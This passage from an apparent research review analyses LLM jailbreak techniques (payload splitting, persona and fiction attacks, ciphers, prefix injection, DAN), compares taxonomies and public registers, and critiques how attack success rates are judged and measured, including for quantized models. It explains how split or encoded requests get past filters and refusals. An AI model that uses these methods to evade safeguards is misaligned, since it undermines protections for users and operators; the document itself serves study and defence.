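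Filters on hosted models have improved since 2023, but payload splitting is still a problem for them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that attackers got past an earlier version of Anthropic's input filter by scattering a request through harmless text, for example across the functions of a computer program.

A success rate measured on a hosted service can mix the effects of filters and refusals. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) addresses this with attacks that test each layer of defence separately. Wei and colleagues' experiments are more useful here than Kang and colleagues' because Wei's team focused on refusal and labelled every reply by hand. They used GPT-4 to pick out the sensitive words in 32 harmful requests, then split those words and sent the resulting prompts to three models. The label "unclear" covers replies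 that neither refused nor answered the harmful question, including those where the model misunderstood the prompt.

| Model | Complied | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34% | 38% | 28% |
| Claude v1.3 | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9% | 53% | 38% |

None of these models complied with more than 3% of the requests when asked directly, so splitting can weaken a trained refusal as well as evade a filter. On Claude v1.3, which resisted the AIM role-play prompt completely, only attacks that combined several techniques did better than splitting. But each model refused at least a quarter of the split requests, so cutting up the sensitive words often failed to hide the harm. These are small samples from 2023 models, and developers have retrained the models' successors many times since.

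Schulhoff suggests in *Payload Splitting* that splitting works on the model itself because the model concentrates on solving the puzzle and stops checking whether the request is harmful. Wei and colleagues treat splitting as a case of mismatched generalisation, since safety training is unlikely to have covered requests in that form. If distraction is the cause, a hard puzzle placed next to a plainly worded harmful request should also reduce refusals, whereas if unfamiliar form is the cause, the puzzle should matter only when it hides the request.

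*HARC* found that disguising a request as programming suppressed the model's internal signal of harm. This lends some support to the second account, because the variable names and plus signs in a split request also make it look like programming, though *HARC* tested a different attack.

The order of the reply may matter too. In the inflation example, ChatGPT began by writing out the joined sentence. A model that does this with a harmful request has opened its reply with something other than a refusal, and Qi and colleagues found that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens. However, the request also then appears in plain words in the model's own text, where it should be easier to recognise. A test could compare the two effects by forbidding the model to write out the joined text in half of the trials.

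### The same meaning in a different structure

Broomfield and colleagues kept the meaning of each request fixed and changed only its structure, because when an attack changes both wording and layout, its results can't show which change mattered. Their standard is that a model that responds safely to one version of a request should respond safely to every version with the same meaning.

The text experiment started with 4,136 harmful instructions and disguised words in each by substituting others according to a key. The prompts also asked for the answer in a simple cipher, in Welsh or in Tamil. Each version was either spread over several messages or combined into one, for a total of 24,816 examples. A judge based on GPT-4 scored each reply from 0 to 1, and any score above 0 counted as a success.

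Averaged over all the models, the attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time in one message and 24.1% in several. This small difference hides large ones. The table shows five of the models, with two of the three kinds of output:

| Model | Cipher, one message | Cipher, several | Welsh, one message | Welsh, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% | 27% | 61% | 30% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 26% | 40% | 84% | 72% |
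| Claude 3 Opus | 10% | 21% | 11% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48% | 43% | 48% | 14% |
| GPT-4 preview | 42% | 48% | 58% | 4% |

With Tamil included, these five models give 15 comparisons, and spreading the text over several messages lowered the success rate in 11 of them, so it doesn't reliably help the attacker. The requests that succeed also differ between the two forms. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only over several messages, and 8.3% worked only in a single message.

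The researchers ran a similar test with pictures of text, putting each instruction either into a single image or into several that the model had to read together. The average success rate was 16.4% for single images and 28.4% for several. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with almost none of the requests in one plain image but with 25% when the same text was split across several. Gemini 1.5 Flash's rate fell slightly, from 47.3% to 42.3%.

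The study is good evidence that safety training does not carry over evenly from one structure to another. It is weaker evidence about splitting within a single prompt, because even the one-message version in the text experiment was encoded. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of where the pieces are placed, not the effect of splitting a plain request. The score also doesn't distinguish refusals from failures to decode the message, since both receive 0.

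Broomfield and colleagues propose a more directly relevant defence, in which a model rewrites the incoming prompt as a plain English instruction before answering. If it refuses the rewritten version, the user gets that refusal. Otherwise, the model answers the original. This reduced the success rate of the two kinds of image attack that had worked best against GPT-4o from 44% to 6%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 13% to 17%. GPT-4o did the rewriting itself, so it could evidently recognise most of these requests as harmful once they were in plain words.

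### The argument from undecidability

Kang and colleagues think prompt filters have limited power because language models can assign variables, join strings and branch, as described above. A model with these abilities resembles a general-purpose computer, so predicting its behaviour may require running it. They therefore limit their claim to filtering "without first running the LLM".

The formal basis is the halting problem. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a perfect checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "loops". The checker would be wrong about this program whichever answer it gave.

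Glukhov and colleagues extend the argument using Rice's theorem, which covers every non-trivial property of what programs compute. For example, a filter might look for programs that print a forbidden word. If we take a program that prints nothing and add a final line that prints the word, the new program prints it only if the original program stops. A perfect filter would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

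This proves less about language models than it seems to. The theorem concerns machines with unlimited time and memory, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that it "does not technically apply" to real systems, whose inputs and memory are bounded. A model's prompt and reply are both limited in length, so anyone can find out what it will write by running it. The theorem also rules out only a filter that is right about every program. A filter could still be right about nearly all the prompts that people send, or it could block every prompt that assembles text from fragments, including some harmless ones.

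Payload splitting is also a poor example of undecidability. Joining two strings always finishes, so the museum's filter could join *x* and *y* itself and find "blue". The visitor might then switch to another disguise, and keeping up with new disguises takes real effort but is not logically impossible.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) avoids the objection about unlimited machines. It uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed amount of computation to open. An attacker hides a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle. A model with enough time can open it and follow the instruction, while a filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist and applies to models built for the purpose, whose behaviour Ball and colleagues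 accept may be contrived. It shows that such fast filters can't protect every possible model, but not that they fail on any particular chat model, least of all a small one that would struggle to open the puzzle.

A filter that can't join strings will miss a payload split across them, even though the model can reassemble it. This is close to what Wei and colleagues call safety-capability parity, the principle that a safety mechanism should be as sophisticated as the model it protects.

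Kang and colleagues' proviso suggests defending against payload splitting by running the model and inspecting its output. The rewriting defence does this with the reassembled request. Cunningham and colleagues instead replaced the prompt filter with one that keeps checking the reply, together with the prompt, as the model writes it. Split requests often became detectable once the model started to respond, because the reply put the fragments back together.

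In tests by people trying to break the system, the older filters had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries and the new one 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. These counts are too small to be strong evidence that the new filter is better. If the two systems were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the new one about a quarter of the time. The tests also covered every kind of jailbreak, not just payload splitting.

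Checking the output also has limits. A user can ask for an encoded answer, which the filter cannot distinguish from nonsense. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if the user might know any reversible code, and the model can write in it, then any text could be a forbidden one in disguise, so the filter must block everything or nothing. They have no equivalent proof for prompts of bounded length. The proof also demands a lot of the model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo could hardly use even Base64. A filter that also checks the prompt will often have access to the instructions for the code. Whoever operates a local build could add either kind of check, but the extra computation is significant on modest hardware. With the rewriting defence, a harmless request takes three runs of the model instead of one.

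### What quantization might change

Quantization could make payload splitting either less or more effective. Rounding errors may weaken a model's ability to follow instructions, which should make it fail more often to join the pieces, but they may also weaken its refusals, which should make it comply more often once it has joined them.

There is indirect evidence for the first prediction. Weaker models lose more of their ability when a jailbreak makes them decode something. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks, most based on ciphers, to multiple-choice questions, mainly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%. Haiku failed mainly at decoding, before it could reason about the question.

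Attacks that split the request can make even a strong model perform much worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two that also disguised the output, and Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other.

These comparisons may exaggerate the effect of quantization. The gap between Haiku and Opus is probably far wider than the gap between a typical 4-bit build and its original, and joining two phrases is easier than reading a cipher. The GPT-3.5 Turbo results are also ambiguous. Wei and colleagues attribute its low compliance with complex attacks to poor comprehension, but it correctly answered a harmless control question that they split the same way. It also refused 17 of the 32 harmful requests, so it must have understood at least part of those. Only the 12 unclear replies look like possible failures to reassemble the request.

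The second prediction is common in papers on compressed models. In *MOMAT*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) state that quantization leaves models highly vulnerable to jailbreaks, and that simple ones can succeed on a compressed model when the original would easily reject them. They cite earlier studies, and the attacks they mention in making this case are role-play, rephrasing and steering over several messages. Kaya found that quantization can either raise or lower compliance. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 mixed jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% as a 4-bit build. In a preliminary set of 200 prompts, Qwen3-4B's compliance rose by a similar amount after quantization. General claims that quantized models are easier to jailbreak are therefore a weak basis for predicting how they respond to split requests.

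No published study appears to have tested single-prompt payload splitting on both a quantized model and its unquantized original. The nearest experiments test other attacks. *Technical Report 139* tried eight multi-turn strategies on four open-weight models at six GGUF quantization levels, with 50 harmful requests for each combination. *Technical Report 140* covers prompts packed with examples of compliance, and harmful instructions placed after a stretch of harmless text. Neither isolates the step where a model joins fragments from a single prompt.

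A direct test would need more than an attack success rate, because the two effects could cancel out. For example, an original model that correctly joins 90% of split requests and complies with 30% of those would have a success rate of 27%. A 4-bit build that joins only 75% but complies with 36% of those would have the same rate, despite being both less capable and less safe. Labelling failed reassembly separately from refusal, as Wei and colleagues' "unclear" category partly does, would reveal the difference. Harmless split requests, such as the one on inflation, would measure the joining step by itself, since the model has no reason to refuse them.

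## How the techniques are catalogued, and how often people use them

Researchers have published dozens of schemes for classifying jailbreaks, and the same prompt can get different labels in different schemes. One example is the museum visitor from earlier, who defines *x* as "bl" and *y* as "ue" and asks which paintings are mostly *x* + *y*. Kang and colleagues would class this prompt as code injection, Wei and colleagues as mismatched generalisation, and Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), as cognitive overload.

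All three labels can be right at once because they describe different properties of a prompt. Kang and colleagues sort prompts by the conventional computer attack they resemble, Wei and colleagues by the weakness in training that lets them succeed, and Giarrusso and colleagues by how they get round a model's safeguards. Other researchers sort them by recognisable tricks of wording. Some describe each attack by several features, such as how it reached the model and what the attacker wanted.

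Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, compared 44 schemes with their own, PIAtlas, which sorts attacks by which part of the text the attacker changes. The table below draws on their comparison. The organisers of HackAPrompt, a prompt-hacking competition, listed 29 techniques. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, including one on prompt injection.

| Scheme | Sorts attacks by | Persona attack | Virtualisation | Payload splitting |
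|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Borrowed security concept | No category | Virtualisation | Code injection |
| Wei and colleagues | Failure in training | Competing objectives | Not named | Mismatched generalisation |
| HackAPrompt | Surface form | Cognitive hacking | Virtualisation | Payload splitting |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Way round the safeguards | Impersonation and fiction | Impersonation and fiction | Cognitive overload |
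| PIAtlas | Part of the text changed | Scenario framing | Scenario framing | Obfuscation |
| OWASP (2026) | Facets: delivery, propagation, encoding | No category | No category | An example only |

A category's success rate can therefore be a poor guide to any one technique in it. Wei and colleagues list payload splitting, the ROT13 cipher (which shifts each letter 13 places) and leetspeak (which swaps letters for similar-looking digits) as examples of mismatched generalisation. Claude v1.3 complied with 59% of split requests, 3% of requests in ROT13 and none in leetspeak. An average for mismatched generalisation would depend mostly on which of these techniques a researcher included.

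Two papers may also use the same name for different things. According to Damianakis and Psounis's comparison, Kang and colleagues use "virtualization" for an invented story, while HackAPrompt uses it for a role that develops over several prompts. Rossi and colleagues' 2024 categorisation uses it for fiction, developer modes and unrestricted AI characters, so their category includes many persona attacks. Like Broomfield and colleagues, they also apply "payload splitting" to parts spread over several prompts.

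Researchers classify even DAN, the best-known jailbreak prompt, in different ways. Giarrusso and colleagues describe it as fictional framing combined with conflicting goals, although their scheme has a separate entry for playing an unrestricted AI. Other schemes in the comparison classify it as cognitive hacking, privilege escalation or direct override.

### Seven families of jailbreak

Giarrusso and colleagues wanted a single scheme that would bring together the overlapping lists in earlier work. They grouped techniques into seven families and divided most families into two further levels:

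- Impersonation and fictional scenarios include role play, stories and respectable pretexts such as academic research.
- Privilege escalation claims special access, for example by announcing a developer mode.
- Persuasion applies social pressure through flattery, urgency, threats or appeals to authority.
- Cognitive overload distracts the model with extra tasks, long filler or a request in pieces.
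- Encoding and obfuscation disguise the wording of the request.
- Goal-conflicting attacks add instructions that compete with refusal, such as a required opening for the reply.
- Data poisoning feeds the model false premises, examples of compliance or a gradually escalating series of requests.

Persona attacks and virtualisation belong to the same family, but at the next level down persona attacks are classed as role play and virtualisation as fictional framing. Payload splitting is close to the boundary between the encoding and overload families. If the museum visitor typed "b.l.u.e", that would be token splitting, which is in the encoding family. Giving the word in two named pieces for the assistant to rejoin is decomposition, which is in the overload family. The two tricks are much the same to the visitor, but only the second requires the model to follow an explicit instruction to join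 the pieces.

The researchers tested whether the taxonomy helps a model recognise jailbreaks. They gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful attacks, and it detected 65.9% without the taxonomy and then 78.0% with it. The gain is unlikely to be chance, since GPT-5 detected 13 attacks it had previously missed and missed only two it had previously detected. But every dialogue was an attack, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the test doesn't show how often GPT-5 would flag innocent conversations.

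GPT-5 did much worse at naming the techniques. With the taxonomy, it found on average 26% of the families that the human annotators had recorded, compared with 22% without it. The task was hard because GPT-5 had to identify which techniques were about to succeed without seeing the final reply. Still, the low score suggests that different labellers may not apply such a scheme in the same way.

### Six parts of a prompt

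PIAtlas starts from a different question. Suppose an attacker has already decided what to ask for. Damianakis and Psounis ask what else in the text the attacker could change to make the model comply, and they identify six parts. Each part corresponds to a decision that, in their simplified account, a model makes before it acts on an instruction. The museum question shows all six:

| Part of the text | PIAtlas class | What the visitor might do |
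|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself | Instruction manipulation | Tell the assistant to drop its rule |
| Its apparent source | Structural spoofing | Format the message as if the museum had sent it |
| Its legibility | Obfuscation | Write the colour as *x* + *y* |
| The reason to comply | Social engineering | Claim to be the museum's director |
| The situation | Scenario framing | Ask Marta, or set the question in a paint shop |
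| The form of the response | Output coercion | Demand a one-word answer |

The six classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 finer forms. Persona, simulation and fiction are separate techniques within scenario framing, and payload splitting belongs to the fragmentation technique. Short rules settle common borderline cases. For instance, a role given to the model is scenario framing, but a role the human claims is social engineering. This rule puts the visitor who asks for Marta and the visitor who poses as the director in different classes.

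In PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis label stretches of text, so one prompt can have several labels. A prompt that requires Marta to answer in one word combines scenario framing with output coercion. Nearly every attack also counts as instruction manipulation, because a plain command is enough to qualify. Damianakis and Psounis deliberately leave out how the text reached the model, what the attacker wanted and how the attacker found the wording. Many earlier schemes mix these with how the prompt is built. HackAPrompt, for example, lists attackers' intentions and delivery routes alongside wording tricks.

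PIAtlas's main limitation here is that it covers prompt injection, in which text overrides the instructions of an application or its user. The museum example qualifies because its rule is part of the prompt. The same trick used against a trained refusal, in a local model with no system prompt, would be a jailbreak and outside PIAtlas's scope. Both kinds of attack use personas and instructions not to refuse, but figures for one may not hold for the other.

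Damianakis and Psounis tested whether the six classes in PIAtlas are enough by going through all 1,488 categories in the 44 earlier schemes. They matched 779 to at least one class, assigned the other 709 to different axes such as delivery or goal, and found none that needed a seventh class. This is reasonable evidence of broad coverage, but it is weaker than an independent test because they designed PIAtlas and also decided which categories belonged on another axis. They call the number six provisional and set out conditions for adding or merging classes.

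They also used Claude Opus 5.5 to label 8,663 attack texts with the scheme. The first author labelled 300 of the texts without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels agreed at 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is far better than GPT-5's result with the seven families, but the tasks were very different. Claude could read the complete attack text and only had to say which techniques were present. The first author had also helped design PIAtlas, so the agreement shows that a model can follow the rules as their author intends, but not whether outsiders would read them the same way.

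### How later papers restate earlier schemes

Researchers who rely on a summary of an older taxonomy may repeat its mistakes. Wei and colleagues proposed two categories of failure, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, credit them with six, adding prefix injection, refusal suppression, "defined-payload attacks" and virtualisation. Wei and colleagues presented prefix injection, which dictates how a reply must begin, and refusal suppression, which bans the usual phrases of refusal, as examples of competing objectives. Payload splitting was only an example of mismatched generalisation, and virtualisation was Kang and colleagues' category.

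The six categories mistakenly mix causes with techniques. "Competing objectives" is a proposed reason why a prompt works, while "prefix injection" describes what the prompt contains. Listing them side by side wrongly suggests that a prompt belongs to only one of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed then used the categories to organise a library of attack strategies, so the error became part of their system's design.

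Giarrusso and colleagues restate the same work more carefully, but their categories match the old ones only approximately. They match their goal-conflicting family to competing objectives and link their encoding family to mismatched generalisation. But Wei and colleagues also used competing objectives to explain role play, which Giarrusso and colleagues put in the impersonation family. Wei and colleagues treated payload splitting and distracting instructions as examples of mismatched generalisation, while Giarrusso and colleagues put both in the overload family. Because of these differences, a result for a new family may not apply to the old category.

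Damianakis and Psounis avoid this problem by treating the two failures as explanations and classifying each of the 30 methods that Wei and colleagues tested. This is the safer way to combine papers. Anyone comparing results on payload splitting should check whether each prompt splits a word, a sentence or a conversation, and ignore the category name.

### What people try

Most published jailbreaks come from researchers, so they are a poor guide to what other people do. *"Do Anything Now"* (2023), by Shen, Chen and colleagues, is the best-known early collection of prompts from the public. It contains 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, most of them sorted into 131 groups of similar prompts. The collection documents a period when users copied and adapted long role-play prompts such as DAN. It is a biased sample of attempts, since few people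 post prompts that failed.

Giarrusso and colleagues recorded failures too. They gave 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B-instruct, a small open-weight model trained on Italian and English. Some of the nine tasks concerned harmful content, bias, private data or false statements, while others involved getting the model to break an arbitrary rule or reveal a secret word or its system prompt. The students wrote mostly in Italian and produced 1,364 dialogues, with about three attacking messages in each. Of these dialogues, 185 (13.6%) succeeded.

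The researchers labelled the dialogues by hand. Many have more than one label, so the rows overlap:

| Family | Dialogues | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Goal-conflicting attacks | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
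| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

A further 51 dialogues relied mainly on ready-made trigger strings that earlier researchers had found by automated search, and 12 of these succeeded (23.5%).

Students used impersonation and fiction in 696 dialogues, or 51.0% of the total. Role play alone was combined with other techniques 331 times, and in 240 of those the model had to play an AI of some kind, usually one without limits. More than two years after DAN first circulated, students given a free choice of technique still used its approach most often.

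However, the family's exact share depends on the taxonomy. The family includes respectable pretexts such as academic research, which PIAtlas mostly classes as social engineering. Students used these pretexts alone in 51 dialogues and with other techniques in 240. If these dialogues were excluded from the family, except those that also used role play or fiction, its share would fall to between 30% and 47%.

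The success rates are much weaker evidence. Data poisoning had the highest rate of the seven families, with 34 successes in 198 dialogues, and encoding had the lowest, with 13 in 139. For two equally effective families chosen in advance, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. Such a gap is considerably more likely between the highest and lowest of seven. The rates for the middle five families are too close together to rank.

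The tasks also differed in difficulty. Students succeeded at breaking the arbitrary rule 48% of the time, far above the overall rate, so a technique they favoured for that task would look effective simply because the task was easier. About half of the successes (94 of 185) came from the three tasks that involved the system prompt, which tested the organisers' instructions rather than trained refusals. The overall rate is therefore a poor measure of how well Minerva's safety training resisted jailbreaks.

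Success rates also vary widely between techniques in the same family. Goal-conflicting attacks succeeded only 11.9% of the time, but prefix injection, a technique in that family, succeeded in 19 dialogues, a rate of 31.1%. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding about the first few tokens. DAN prompts did about as well, with 7 successes in 22 dialogues, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 53%. The family rate of 13.1% is almost useless for judging payload splitting, because the family also includes long filler text, distracting instructions and requests for computer code.

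Collected attempts can show which techniques people try, but not which works best for the same effort, because people don't choose techniques at random or try them all equally hard. A student may begin with role play because it is familiar and switch only after it fails, so the later technique is used on harder cases. Another may give up on one method after a single message and refine a different one for half an hour. A fair comparison would apply every technique to the same requests, with the same number of attempts and equally skilled attackers.

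The techniques people use also vary with the target. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,000 attack texts from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people sent emails designed to take control of an AI assistant. Scenario framing, the class that contains personas and fiction, appeared in 4% of them, and obfuscation, which contains payload splitting, appeared in 69%. In their collection of texts from 13 benchmarks, scenario framing appeared in 14% and obfuscation in 5%.

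The competitors probably differed from the Italian students because they faced different defences and had a different goal. Filters screened the competitors' emails, which gave them a reason to disguise the wording, and they wanted the assistant to perform an action instead of describing something forbidden. The students mostly talked to a model directly. If this explanation is right, people attacking a local build without filters should behave more like the students and use personas and fiction more than payload splitting. The evidence is indirect, and the largest records of real attempts are not available to check it. Damianakis and Psounis note that the security company Lakera holds more than 40 million private submissions from Gandalf, a game in which players try to make a model reveal a password.

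### What public registers record

Public registers of attacks serve different purposes from a research taxonomy. Some describe general types of attack to give security teams a shared vocabulary, and others collect individual prompts or incidents.

MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, belongs mainly to the first kind. It groups techniques by the tactics they serve. Its entry for jailbreaks, AML.T0054, lists strategies that include switching persona, fiction and hypotheticals, gradual escalation over several messages, and disguising the request. Personas and virtualisation are thus examples within this entry and have no identifiers of their own. ATLAS also publishes case studies of incidents. The one on an attack against the workplace assistant Slack AI, for example, gives the date, the security firm responsible and the product attacked.

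OWASP's 2026 entry on prompt injection, LLM01, treats jailbreaking as prompt injection aimed at breaking safety rules. It describes an attack by how the text arrives (in a user's message, a retrieved document or a tool's output), how the attack spreads (it may act once, persist in a system's memory or copy itself to other agents) and how the text is encoded. These properties help a company decide which inputs to inspect, but they hardly distinguish the three techniques. The entry includes payload splitting in one example scenario but has no category for personas or fiction.

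Neither set of categories includes the model's precision. This is understandable in a catalogue of general techniques, since a persona attack is the same kind of attack whichever copy receives it. The omission matters more in collections of individual attacks. PICorpus, which Damianakis and Psounis assembled from 20 public datasets, contains 444,498 distinct attack texts. Each record has ten fields, including the source dataset, whether a person or a program wrote the text, the application it was aimed at and the original technique label. No field gives the target model, so a user can't tell from the record whether anyone has tried the text on a quantized copy.

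Mozilla's 0DIN programme, which pays people to report weaknesses in AI systems, and the testing company Promptfoo also keep public databases of individual jailbreaks. For an operator of a local model, the useful details in an entry would be the exact build (including the quantization method and level), the system prompt and the number of attempts. The name "Llama-3.1-8B" alone could mean the 16-bit original, a Q4_K_M file or a Q2_K file.

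Research datasets can have the same gap. Giarrusso and colleagues name the exact version of Minerva that the students attacked but do not state its precision. Their 1,364 dialogues are a valuable record of what people typed, but testing whether quantization changed the replies would require resending the messages to both the original model and a quantized build.

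## How attack success is measured

Sending the same jailbreaks to a model and its quantized build gives a fair comparison only if the rest of the test stays the same. Besides the model and the attack, researchers need to fix seven things:

| Setting | How it can change the success rate |
|---|---|
| Requests | Models comply more readily with mild requests |
| Number of attempts | More tries at each request give more chances of success |
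| Temperature | Higher values make the choice of each token more random |
| Reply length | A low limit can cut off a reply before it reaches anything harmful |
| System prompt | Standing instructions can strengthen or weaken refusal |
| Chat template | Its markers show the model where each message starts and ends |
| Judge | Judges differ in what they count as success |

Some of these effects are large. For example, the persona prompt worked on GPT-4 only when it was in the system prompt. Differences in chat templates are easy to overlook because two programs can wrap the same typed message in different markers.

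A poorly chosen set of requests can make an attack success rate almost meaningless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a benchmark of 160 supposedly harmful requests. Its makers had reported success rates of 31% to 52% without any attack, depending on the model. But one request was for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it would not break any reasonable safety policy.

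A published rate may also reflect one favourable version of an attack. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) propose measuring this by subtracting the average rate from the best version's rate and dividing the result by the best version's rate. If the best version succeeds 60% of the time and the average is 30%, the measure is 0.5.

### Four kinds of judge

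The simplest method checks each reply for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counts any reply without one as a success. It takes little compute and is repeatable, but it ignores the rest of the reply. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) found that, in tests on Claude and GPT models, phrase matching gave higher success rates than a judge that read the content.

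A language model can grade the content of a reply using a written rubric. With StrongREJECT, a widely used rubric, the model judges whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0. Any other reply scores (specificity + convincingness − 2)/8, so ratings of 4 and 3 give 0.625.

Safety classifiers are models trained specifically to label text as harmful or harmless. They don't need long instructions, but they can fail on replies unlike those in their training data. Human labels are the usual standard for checking the other three methods, but they are slow to collect, and people disagree about borderline cases.

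*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels. For the five that relied on a general-purpose model, Mu used a version of Qwen modified not to refuse, since an ordinary model might refuse to grade harmful text. On 400 replies, some of them refusals, the best judge was JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for the HarmBench classifier.

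Judging is harder once the obvious refusals are gone. Mu's second set had 330 replies and no refusals, and human labellers counted only 73 of the replies as successful jailbreaks. The judge from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, was 85.5% accurate on this set, but labelling every reply a failure would have been 78% accurate. More than a third of the replies the judge counted as successes were failures.

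Judges performed much worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), which compared four of them, including HarmBench's classifier, with human labels for 6,642 replies from four open-weight models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than guessing.

The conflict with Mu's results probably comes mostly from how Schwinn and colleagues chose the replies. They labelled only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, and the human labels agreed with that judge for 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups.) The sample therefore left out nearly all the easy cases. "A coin flip" is a fair warning about using these judges for attacks that produce many replies and keep whichever one a judge flags, but it is too harsh a description of the judges in general.

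A judge's errors can also create a difference between two models that behave identically. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected result as

reported rate = *t* · *a* + *f* · (1 − *a*)

where *a* is the true success rate, *t* is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 50%. If the judge catches 90% of the first model's successes and wrongly counts 30% of its failures, it reports 60%. If the figures for the second model are 76% and 16%, it reports 46%. The judge is 80% accurate on both.

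Even if the same judge scores an original model and its quantized build, its errors may not cancel out, because quantization may change the style of the replies. Researchers would need to check the judge's verdicts on a sample of replies from each model against human labels. *Technical Report 139*, the multi-turn study mentioned earlier, found only weak agreement between its judges, so this is a practical concern for compressed models.

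### Eight attacks, three judges

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration that measured attack success depends on the judge. It tests eight published attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B with the same 50 harmful requests, and scores the results by phrase matching, with a classifier, and with Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT instructions. The table averages the rates over the three models. Its second column gives the maximum number of replies a model could produce for one request.

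| Attack | Replies | Phrase matching | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Rewording by another model (PAIR) | 9 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewording by the target itself | 25 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Searched-for suffix (GCG) | 1 | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
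| Genetic search (AutoDAN) | 1 | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of compliance | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 1 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The translation attack ranked first under two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's final replies to this attack and found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English. These replies don't refuse the request, but they don't help with it either.

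The Qwen3 judge looks the most sensible here, but that doesn't make its other figures reliable, because nobody checked it against independent human labels. The same model also wrote the persuasion prompts and guided PAIR's search, so persuasion may rank first partly because Qwen3's writing matches what it rates highly. The attacks also had different numbers of tries, so the table can't rank them fairly under any judge.

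It is also unclear whether these results are for full-precision or quantized models. Nguyen and colleagues ran Llama 2 and Vicuna in Ollama and list settings such as temperature, but they don't give the precision of the builds, even though recording it is an item on their own checklist for researchers. Ollama's default downloads are usually 4-bit, so both models may well have been quantized. Without knowing the exact builds, nobody can use the figures as a baseline for measuring the effect of quantization.

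### Replies in character

Role-play and fiction are hard for every kind of judge to score. Suppose the museum visitor asks Marta, the retired painter, for the colour of the sky. She might answer that a painter never gives away her palette. Phrase matching would count this refusal as a success because it contains no standard refusal phrase. She might also stay in role and talk at length about the light over the harbour without naming a colour. Or she might say, "I'm sorry, my dear, but I cannot lie to you. It's blue." Phrase matching would count that as a refusal, even though she names the colour.

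A judge that reads the content could sort out these three replies, but it still needs a rule for harmful content inside a story, and existing rules differ. According to Mu, a judge called JailbreakRadar counts fictionalised content as a success if it makes useful progress towards the request. StrongREJECT gives a low score to a story that is vague or unconvincing. In Schwinn and colleagues' study, human labellers counted compliance presented as fiction as harmful, without considering whether the instructions would work. Their labels would differ from human labels made under a stricter rule.

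In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, DeepInception, which nests one fictional scene inside another, had a success rate of 66% by phrase matching, 37.3% by the Qwen3 judge and zero by the classifier. The classifier may have missed harmful content because it was in a story, or the Qwen3 judge may have counted detailed but useless fiction as a success. Only human labels for the individual replies could settle this. Until then, success rates for persona and virtualisation attacks deserve more doubt than rates for plain requests.

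### Several attempts at the same request

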